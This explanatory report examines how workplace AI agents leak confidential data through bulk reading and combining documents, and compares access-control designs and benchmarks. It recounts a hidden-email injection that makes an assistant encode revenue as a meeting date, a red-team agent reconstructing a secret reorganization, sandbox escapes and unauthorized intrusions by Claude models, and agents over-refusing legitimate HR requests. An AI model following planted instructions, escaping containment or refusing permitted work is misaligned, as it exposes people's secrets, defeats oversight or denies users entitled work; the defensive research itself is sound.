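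The price of the most capable models has fallen much less. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written in September (a token is a word or part of one). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced prices of $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. If an Enron email averages 1,000 tokens, including the earlier messages it quotes, the collection has 500 million tokens, and Fable 5.2 would read it for about $4,000. A smaller model that now matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably cost far less.

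The cost per person, about $27, matters more than the total. Each employee accounts for about 3,300 emails on average, which would take a person 28 hours to read at half a minute each. Even the expensive model therefore replaces an hour of snooping for about a dollar. Each further question about the same employee could cost only about 67 cents, because Anthropic lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens for text that Claude Fable 5.2 has recently processed and the system has stored.

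A curious employee whose company already pays for an AI assistant may spend nothing to use it. But the assistant doesn't read a whole mailbox to answer one question. If it fetched 25 emails per search, it would need more than 130 searches to read 3,300. Few people would type that many requests, but an agent can keep searching until it has read them all.

### Reading in bulk, combining and acting

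Bulk reading mainly makes existing permission mistakes more dangerous. Employees don't use most of their access, but an agent working for them could use much more of it. Tedium doesn't stop an agent, as Bargury argued about friction. If the company corrects the permissions, the agent can no longer read the overshared files.

Correcting permissions helps much less when an agent combines documents. The agent may draw on sources that its user has good reason to read and work out a fact that no single document contains.

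An agent that can take actions can also pass information to people who aren't allowed to see it. It might read a confidential file for a manager who has access, then include a sentence from that file in an email to the whole department. File permissions don't prevent this because nobody else in the department has to open the file.

### How harmless documents add up

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) considers several agents, each holding a different set of facts. One might match customer numbers to names, while another matches customer numbers to the devices people bought. Neither set is sensitive alone, but if one of the devices is a glucose monitor, joining the two lists suggests that a named customer has diabetes. A leak through combination occurs if someone can question the agents and reconstruct a secret that none of them holds with high accuracy, perhaps with the help of public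 information or a company's organization chart.

*The security assumption agentic AI just broke* (2026), a first-person article on CIO.com, describes something similar inside a company. In a red-team exercise, a tester tried to make an IT support agent fail. The agent could read support tickets, policy documents in SharePoint and the staff directory, and it could draft replies but not send them. Starting from a routine request for access, it took less than two hours to piece together a reorganization that was still in progress and that nobody involved was cleared to discuss. According to the writer, no permission was wrong and every step followed company policy.

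The article doesn't list the documents the agent used, but an invented example shows how it could happen. Someone files a ticket to give 12 customer service employees access to the warehouse system by 1 March. The directory shows that their manager's contract ends the day before. According to a SharePoint page, IT sets up access this way when a team changes departments. Each item is useful to IT support, but together they suggest that the team is moving to logistics without its manager.

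The exercise is weaker evidence than the Enron experiment. The writer doesn't name the company or publish records of what the agent did. It is also unclear how much the tester steered the agent after the first ticket, which matters because red-team testers try to produce a failure. The account shows how such a leak could happen but gives little evidence of how often one would happen while an agent handled ordinary tickets. An experienced support technician might also have guessed the reorganization from the same ticket.

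The writer argues that companies unintentionally depended on human hesitation. An analyst might pause before running a dozen sensitive searches in a row, or stop at the seventh step because something feels wrong. This hesitation is different from the difficulty of searching, because a skilled analyst can find documents quickly and still have qualms about combining them.

Checking each step separately can't catch this kind of harm, because a reviewer would be right to approve any one of them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells a friend something in confidence. The friend mentions it at a dinner, and a guest later repeats it to the person's employer. The paper sets three conditions for a privacy harm of this type: each step is lawful by itself, each is necessary for the harm, and the whole chain moves the information out of the setting where the person shared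 it and has a real effect on them.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, calls leaks from combined information the outcome most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least. Permission filtering, one such control, checks whether the user may open each document but cannot check what the documents reveal together.

### Contextual integrity

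The dinner guest repeated something true that nobody had stolen. Researchers often explain what went wrong using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. The theory describes each flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the sender shares it with the recipient.

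Changing only the recipient can make an information flow improper, as when a payroll clerk tells a teammate instead of a manager what an employee earns. Changing the terms can also make it improper, even when the right person receives the right information. For example, the clerk might give the manager the figure for the annual pay review, and the manager might then use it to tease the employee in a meeting.

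A SharePoint permission specifies who may open a file and, loosely, what information they may see, but not the terms on which they may use it. A Norwegian official may therefore have permission to read two job applications by the same person and still be wrong to let an assistant assess them together.

The norms can be hard to establish because they differ between companies, and colleagues may disagree about whether a team should know that a member is ill. Some norms also protect wrongdoing. The men on the Enron call presumably expected the conversation to stay between them, and few people would want an auditor's agent to respect that. Contextual integrity can account for this case because an audit is a different setting with its own norms, but the agent would need information showing that it was working for an auditor.

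### Whether agents hold back what doesn't belong

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, uses contextual integrity to test how well agents keep secrets at work. In each of its 125 scenarios, an agent has to write to someone on an employee's behalf, such as a boss, a subordinate, a colleague or an outside client. The agent searches the employee's simulated emails, chats and meeting notes, where it can find four pieces of information the recipient needs and four the recipient shouldn't get. In a negotiation, for instance, the agent shouldn't tell the other side the price at which its own side would walk away.

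The employee was allowed to read all eight pieces, so permission filtering would not have removed any of them. The agent had to work out from the situation what to leave out. Another language model then judged which pieces appeared in the final message.

Fu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Scenarios with at least one leak | Sensitive items leaked | Necessary items passed on |
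|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 51% | 27% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 11% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 9% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 6% | 53% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, partly because it left out so much information of every kind. Models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. When GPT-5 leaked, it revealed an average of 1.6 of the four sensitive items. The models leaked more often in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and they were generally more careful with outsiders than with colleagues. Greater care with outsiders makes sense if the main worry is a leak to a competitor, but it doesn't protect an employee whose medical details go to the boss.

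GPT-5 leaked more sensitive information when the user stressed that the task was important and asked for a thorough answer. When the user listed sources to consult without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of scenarios with a leak nearly doubled. The agent also passed on less of the information the recipient needed. The users in these tests behaved like busy employees who want a complete report, not like people trying to extract secrets.

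Within the GPT-4.1 family, larger models did the job better and leaked more. Fu and colleagues think smaller models leaked less because they often overlooked sensitive details in long documents. If so, the weaker models exposed less for much the same reason as bad search, because they failed to find the information. Having GPT-5 reason more before answering reduced its leaks only slightly. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut the share of scenarios with a leak from 28 to 21 percent, but it also cut the share of needed information that reached the recipient from 93 to 81 percent.

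These percentages are a poor guide to what happens in a real office. Language models wrote most of the scenarios, and GPT-5.2 both helped build the test and judged the results, although human reviewers agreed with its judgments 83 to 91 percent of the time. Companies can now buy newer models, which may be more discreet, but the GPT-4.1 results are a reason not to assume that more capable models are.

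The researchers also gave the agent access to four secrets every time, while many real tasks involve none. Suppose 5,000 employees each have an agent write one message a week, and one message in ten draws on material that contains secrets. At GPT-5's rate, about 140 messages a week would still contain something the recipient shouldn't know, even if the company corrected every permission.

### Whether agents are easier to control than employees

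Agents have some advantages over employees. They don't envy a colleague's salary or gossip about it, and a company can record what they do in much more detail. When an employee opens a salary file, the log shows which file and when, but not what the employee was looking for or whom they told. An agent's log can include the user's request, each search, each document the agent read and the text it wrote.

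A company can search those logs more thoroughly than any employer could examine its staff's past conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a search, which the company began after Claude models got into outsiders' systems without authorization during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a broader search of about 481 million transcripts, using software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious.

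However, the fourth incident happened in January and Anthropic didn't find it until August, so a search of the logs may come too late to stop a secret from spreading. The log may also become sensitive itself. In the red-team exercise, a full record would have contained the plan the agent had reconstructed, so anyone allowed to read the record could have learned of the plan.

Many companies keep poorer records than Anthropic. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved* reports a 2026 survey of 459 respondents, in which 33 percent said their organizations send logs of AI access to their security monitoring system. Only 27 percent could produce a complete record of an AI system's activity within one business day, and about half couldn't produce one at all. Kiteworks sells software for this purpose, so it benefits from low figures. But even if the true shares were twice as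 high, many companies would be relying on logs they can't readily use.

A company can also give an agent less access than its user has, as several proposals recommend, or limit what the agent remembers. The Norwegian official who reads one job application can't forget it before starting the next. A university could start a new agent for each application and give it only that file, which would separate the two assessments better than any instruction to a person. This fails if the software keeps memories between tasks, or if the official then asks a third agent to compare the results.

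Limiting what an agent can do doesn't stop it from combining information from the documents it reads. The support agent in the exercise couldn't send its drafts, but an employee checking one could have read about the reorganization in it. Agents may also get around technical limits. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) report in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that recent Claude models reached outside deliberately weakened test environments in a fifth to a third of cases, although simple precautions cut this by up to 96 percent.

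Training may be the biggest advantage, because a developer who trains one model changes every copy of it, whereas an employer has to persuade 5,000 employees to be discreet. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) applies this to research agents that read a company's documents and search the web. Each search may look harmless, but an outsider who sees them all could guess the company's plans, for example from searches for warehouse rents in one city and the rules on mass layoffs there. During training, a second model is given only the agent's web searches and tasked with inferring private information from them. The agent loses reward for searches that make this easier. Because the penalty depends on the whole series of searches, it can discourage combinations that a check on each search would allow.

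Training a model to refuse is less reliable when the refusal depends on why someone is asking. Carlini and colleagues had to tell a model that they wanted to remove the social security numbers in the Kennedy files before it would copy them out. It then refused for only 1,067 of more than 80,000 pages. Removing such numbers is legitimate work, and the model could not check the claim. An employee who wants to know a colleague's salary could say they need it for the pay review.

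A workplace agent could look up the employee's job in the staff directory. That would catch a salesperson who claimed to be doing payroll work, but not a payroll clerk who was just curious. Refusals also don't stop a criminal who copies a mailbox and reads it with another model.

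## Proposals to give assistants less access than their users

A company that trains its assistant to be discreet still depends on the model's judgment every time someone asks a question. It can depend on that judgment less by withholding some documents from the assistant, even ones the user is allowed to open. Some proposals limit the assistant's access based on who else will read its output, and others based on what the task requires.

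### When other people will read the answer

Permission filtering normally checks only the access of the user who makes the request. But users often ask for something that other people will read, such as an email, a shared document or a summary for a meeting. The assistant may then use files that those people can't open.

*Position*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, proposes that an assistant should use a document only if everyone involved may read it. The paper calls this participant-aware access control. For an email, those involved are the sender and every recipient, including anyone copied in. For a shared document, they are everyone who can read it.

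Suppose Ana can open documents 1, 2 and 3, and Ben can open 2, 3 and 4. Ana asks her assistant to draft a reply to Ben. Ordinary filtering would let the assistant use 1, 2 and 3, but the participant rule limits it to 2 and 3, which both of them can open. If Ana copies in Carla, who can open 3 and 5, the assistant can use only document 3.

The rule would prevent accidents in which the assistant includes something from document 1 in the reply because it seems relevant. Bhatt and colleagues also want to stop deliberate attacks. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the text, telling the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions of dollars and propose that number as the day of the month. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the email,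 and Bob learns the revenue. Software that scans outgoing messages for confidential figures would probably miss the leak too.

Under the participant rule, the revenue file never reaches the model, because Bob can't open it. This is more dependable than the agent's discretion, which failed regularly in the workplace tests by Fu and colleagues. Bhatt and colleagues say the design "provably protects confidentiality", but this holds only for the participants and permissions the software checks. It wouldn't stop Ben from forwarding the reply to someone who can't open document 2, or Ana from typing a secret into her request.

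The paper allows one exception. If Ana reviews drafts before they go out, the assistant may ask for her consent to use document 1. If the assistant sends emails by itself, it must leave the document out. Offices need some such exception because people constantly pass on facts from files that the recipient can't open. For example, a manager may tell an employee about a raise without sharing the pay spreadsheet. But under the exception, the protection depends on Ana's attention, so the consent request should name the file to help her notice if a reply about a meeting draws on revenue figures.

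The rule does not protect a file that the company has overshared with everyone involved. If document 2 is a list of planned redundancies on a public site, Ana and Ben can both open it, so the assistant may quote it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and that someone must find and correct the mistakes. They cite the 2024 reports of Copilot showing employees HR documents as an example of a leak, but the rule would not have helped there because those employees had permission to open the documents.

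Giving an assistant less access than its user could even encourage oversharing. If Ana's assistant can't use a document when she writes to Ben, she can approve its use each time, or she can share the document's folder with Ben's whole department so that she is never asked again.

### How much material the participant rule removes

The more people take part, the fewer documents the assistant can use. Suppose Ana can open 10,000 documents and is preparing a summary for a meeting with five colleagues. If each colleague independently has a 50% chance of having access to any given document, the assistant can use about 312 of them (10,000 × 0.5^5). Real colleagues get much of their access through the same groups, so the loss within a team would be smaller.

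The assistant would lose the most useful material when writing to outsiders. A customer can open almost none of a company's files, so the assistant could use only past correspondence with that customer and public material. A sales employee who wants a quote based on the internal price list would have to approve the use of the list each time. Bhatt and colleagues don't measure how much useful material the rule would remove from real emails or meetings.

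Microsoft has deployed the idea in a different setting with Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies train a model further on their own documents. A model trained on pay files might reveal pay policy to anyone who uses it, and filtering search results can't remove what the model has already learned. Bhatt and colleagues therefore allow people to use such a model only if they have permission to open every document it was trained on.

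If a company trains a model on all its documents, nobody may be allowed to use it. A model for everyone can be trained only on documents open to all staff. To find a compromise, the software takes each distinct access list and gathers every document that all the people on it can open. It then adds anyone else who can open all those documents. Each combination's score is the number of people multiplied by the number of documents, and the software picks the highest. If 20 lawyers share 3,000 contracts and 500 employees share 100 handbooks, the scores are 60,000 and 50,000, so the software would choose the lawyers' model. When there is no tuned model that all participants may use, the assistant has to fall back on a general one.

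### An agent with its own identity

Even with the participant rule, an agent that writes only for Ana can read everything she can. Other proposals would limit the agent to one task. It would get its own identity, a stated purpose, a short list of sources and an end date for its access.

At the invented logistics company, 950 people can open Ruth's folder, which contains suppliers' quotes and a list of warehouse workers' medical conditions. Suppose a finance employee with access asks an agent to compare the quotes. With inherited access, the agent can also search the medical list. With task-limited access, it can open only the quotes, and only until Friday. Unlike the participant rule, this can protect an overshared file even if nobody has noticed the mistake. But the company would have to grant access to the quotes alone, because access to the whole folder would include the medical list.

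The agent needs a separate identity so that SharePoint can distinguish it from the finance employee and deny it files that the employee may open. Large software companies already sell agent identity services. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and similar services from Google and Amazon. But the company must still limit what each identity can access. If many people use an agent that has broad access of its own, they can all reach whatever it can read, as with a badly designed service account. The agent should therefore be able to open only files that both it and its current user may read.

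Some products also offer access that expires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub, where programmers store code in collections called repositories. An app can get a credential that works for one hour and only for named repositories. A time limit would have ended access for the staff who joined Ruth's project for a few weeks, without anyone having to remember to remove them. It gives much less protection during the task, because an agent can read a great many documents in an hour.

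Most permissions that programs receive are broader than a single task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which criticizes OAuth, the usual standard for giving apps access to an account, points out that a permission can let an agent transfer money but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. A permission to read email tends to cover the whole mailbox. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends limits at several levels, including which tools the agent has, which file or recipient each step involves, and how much of a result reaches the model. An agent checking when a contract ends might then receive only the date instead of the whole contract.

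### Designs for enforcing narrower access

Under mandatory access control, a central system enforces rules that individual users and programs can't override. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built and tested SEAgent, a version for agents. Each tool, agent and document database gets labels, such as how sensitive it is and whether its contents are trustworthy. SEAgent records how information moves during a task and checks the path against its rules. One rule blocks an agent from sending an email after it has read highly sensitive personal data, which file permissions alone can't do.

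On a benchmark of hidden instructions in emails, web pages and similar material, attacks succeeded 39 percent of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In a test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms when a task needed one or two tools, but did in about 5 percent of tasks that needed three or more. A version of SEAgent that carries information between requests made the correct tool call 68 percent of the time, versus 73 percent for the unprotected agent.

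The perfect score against attacks is less impressive because Ji and colleagues wrote rules for these types of attack and labeled the tools in advance. They also assumed that agents exceed their task only when an outsider manipulates them, so the tests don't show what SEAgent would do when an honest employee asks an ordinary question and the answer is in an overshared file. The labels don't update automatically, so a database marked as general keeps that label after someone adds a medical list. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule.

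Sure's proposal addresses the honest employee more directly, but it is a reference model that nobody has tested. It calls for "identity-aware retrieval", in which the software checks the user, the agent, the purpose and any time limit before it fetches a document, then records the decision and the reason for it. This would suit the Norwegian official who may open two job applications by the same person but must assess them separately, because an agent tasked with assessing one application would not get the other. An ordinary access list can't specify a purpose. But someone has to state the purpose truthfully, and an official who wanted to compare the applications could start a task with a broader purpose.

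### Predicting what a task needs

Setting limits by hand for every request would take longer than many of the tasks, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) used 600 written tasks from an invented company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Limiting agents to what their department might ever need removed 28 percent of the access, weighted by risk. Adding a model that predicts the needs of each task raised this to 84 percent, though that figure includes access the agent needed.

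Noyan tested the predictions on 100 tasks:

| Model making the prediction | Tasks denied something they needed | Tasks given something extra |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for this purpose | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should deny needed access in fewer than 10 percent of tasks and reach a precision of at least 90 percent. Neither model met both targets at any setting. If 5,000 employees each gave an agent ten tasks a week, even the lower denial rate, 11 percent, would affect 5,500 of the 50,000 weekly tasks.

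The excess access also tended to be the kind that exposes documents. At the setting Noyan recommends for the small model, permissions to read databases, email and the company wiki made up 58 percent of the unnecessary grants. Each of these permissions is also broad, so even a correct grant of email access doesn't specify which emails the task needs.

An agent's access needs are hard to predict, partly because they often become clear only while it is working. One of the suppliers' quotes might refer to a contract in another folder, which nobody could have predicted from the request. Vague requests make prediction harder. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models in an earlier benchmark could withhold access a task needed while granting access it didn't. In another benchmark, models made more errors when requests were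 incomplete or stressed convenience, as is common in offices.

Least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its task requires, doesn't always point to a single set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. For 30 to 33 percent of them, several minimal sets would work, each allowing different operations. An agent that needs a client's phone number might find it in either the user's contacts or the user's email. Neither permission includes the other, but most people would rather give access to their contacts. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access.

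*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a design in which a language model proposes short-lived access for the current task, and a program with fixed rules checks the proposal before the agent can change anything. The check can catch a proposal that breaks a rule, but not one that follows the rules and grants more access than the task needs.

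### Asking the model to apply the rules

A company could instead leave the assistant's access broad and give the model the access rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with questions about databases. The test used four roles, ranging from full access to access to only a few harmless tables. The model received the question, the user's role and the access policy, and had to write a database query or refuse.

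The researchers compared a single model, a pair in which GPT-4o-mini checked the query before it ran, and a model with extra training on access rules. The scores below combine the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden questions that the models refused. A perfect score is 1.

| Arrangement | Simpler databases | Larger databases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.80 | 0.70 |
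| GPT-4o-mini with a checker | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B alone | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B with a checker | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B with extra training | 0.93 | 0.66 |

A checker helped every model. Extra training gave the best result on databases like those in the training data, but much of the gain disappeared on larger databases. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway.

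Longer policies caused more mistakes. Klisura and colleagues report that the share of queries wrongly permitted rose from 5.5 percent with short policies to 33 percent with long ones when GPT-4o-mini checked its own work, and from 8 to 40 percent for the specially trained model. The 33 percent figure is doubtful, because the checker refused 97 percent of forbidden questions under long policies in the same table. It may instead be the share of legitimate questions that the checker blocked. Either way, GPT-4o-mini's overall score fell from 0.90 to 0.69. The long policies averaged about 23,000 characters, far shorter than the access lists for millions of SharePoint files.

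Those models were small and are now old, but newer ones also make many mistakes. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models from spring 2026 on pairs of identical requests, one authorized and one not. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo's author is a verified colleague in one version and an unverified outsider in the other. Models handled 5.8 percent of pairs correctly without information on who wrote the memo or what the user may do, and 49 percent with it.

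Siu and colleagues then calculated the effect of having software block every unauthorized action. The result rose only to 63 percent, because the models still failed to carry out 37 percent of the authorized requests. The most common stated reason was that the material was sensitive, such as HR data. An HR manager would be unable to use such an assistant for much of the job.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested more recent models as agents with broader access than the person asking. The best, GPT 6.2 Astra, handled 60 of 100 pairs correctly, and Gemini 4 Neon nearly matched it. Neon read protected records too early in 34 percent of the unauthorized cases, while Astra did so in 6 percent but refused or delayed 32 percent of legitimate requests.

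Across all 11 model configurations, 78 percent of violations in the unauthorized cases were premature reads. For example, an agent asked to pay an invoice might open the recipient's confidential bank record while still looking up the payment policy, then correctly refuse to pay. The record would remain in the model's context, where a later answer could draw on it.

Zhao and Lin had kept tasks partly because models struggled with them, so these scores probably understate how well the models do in ordinary work. They also wrote a separate set of tasks before running any model on it. Four models succeeded on 31 to 86 percent of tasks with protected records, and on 97 to 100 percent when the request listed which checks to make without giving the results. The models could apply a rule once they knew which one mattered. But a company that can list the checks for a task can often have ordinary software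 run them before the record reaches the model.

### Filtering compared with instructions

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compares instructing a model about access with filtering what it sees, using forbidden tools instead of forbidden documents. Over 200 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool 68.5 percent of the time when it had no instructions about access, and 11.5 percent of the time when it was told which tools were allowed. When software removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, the rate was necessarily zero for all three models tested. Permission filtering removes forbidden documents in the same way.

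Some documents mix information that a reader is allowed to see with information that the reader is not, so the software can't just remove the whole file. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal calculations to match the reader's permission level. In tests with medical and administrative records, two small models revealed restricted details in 9 and 42 percent of answers when the access rules were only in their instructions. With the better version of the method, the rates were 0 and 2.5 percent. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using the method alongside existing access controls.

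Filtering is clearly the better way to enforce a correct permission. When the permission is wrong, a model's judgment may still be useful, because the filter will pass a salary file on a public site to anyone who asks. A model that refuses requests for HR data would wrongly refuse the HR manager, but it might also refuse the sales employee who was never supposed to have access. The same caution lowered the scores in Siu and colleagues' tests, but it could protect an overshared file. A company could use it to flag the file for its owner to review and leave the decision about access to a person.

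### Approvals and lost answers

When software can't tell whether an agent needs a file, it can ask the user. *Beyond OAuth* warns that if every action needs its own permission, users end up confirming every step. If an employee gives an agent ten tasks a day, and 21 percent of them need something that the software withheld, as with Noyan's small model, the employee would get about 460 approval requests in a 220-day working year, and most people would read the later ones less carefully than the first.

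SEAgent lets users avoid repeated questions by always allowing a particular pattern, which creates a permanent exception. Each exception may be sensible when the user grants it, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that reasonable additions can add up to too much access. Ruth's folder came to be open to 950 people in this way. The paper also recommends that the approval request use facts from the system that grants access, not the agent's explanation, because a hidden instruction in a document could make the agent give a false reason.

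Information that an assistant leaves out is harder to notice than a request for approval. If it omits a contract because one person at a meeting can't open it, the summary may look complete and still be wrong. The assistant could report that it withheld something without naming it, but that might reveal that a secret exists. Employees who keep getting incomplete answers may paste the withheld file into another chatbot, much as others shared passwords when file permissions got in their way.

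Narrow access works best for tasks that repeat. An agent that compares suppliers' quotes every Monday needs mostly the same files each week, so the company can start by giving it access to one folder, see which requests fail and add what is missing. An employee who asks a general assistant about the status of a client's account may need information from an email, contract or note that nobody thought to give the assistant access to. To answer such questions well, the assistant needs access nearly as broad as its user's, and that access would include any overshared files.
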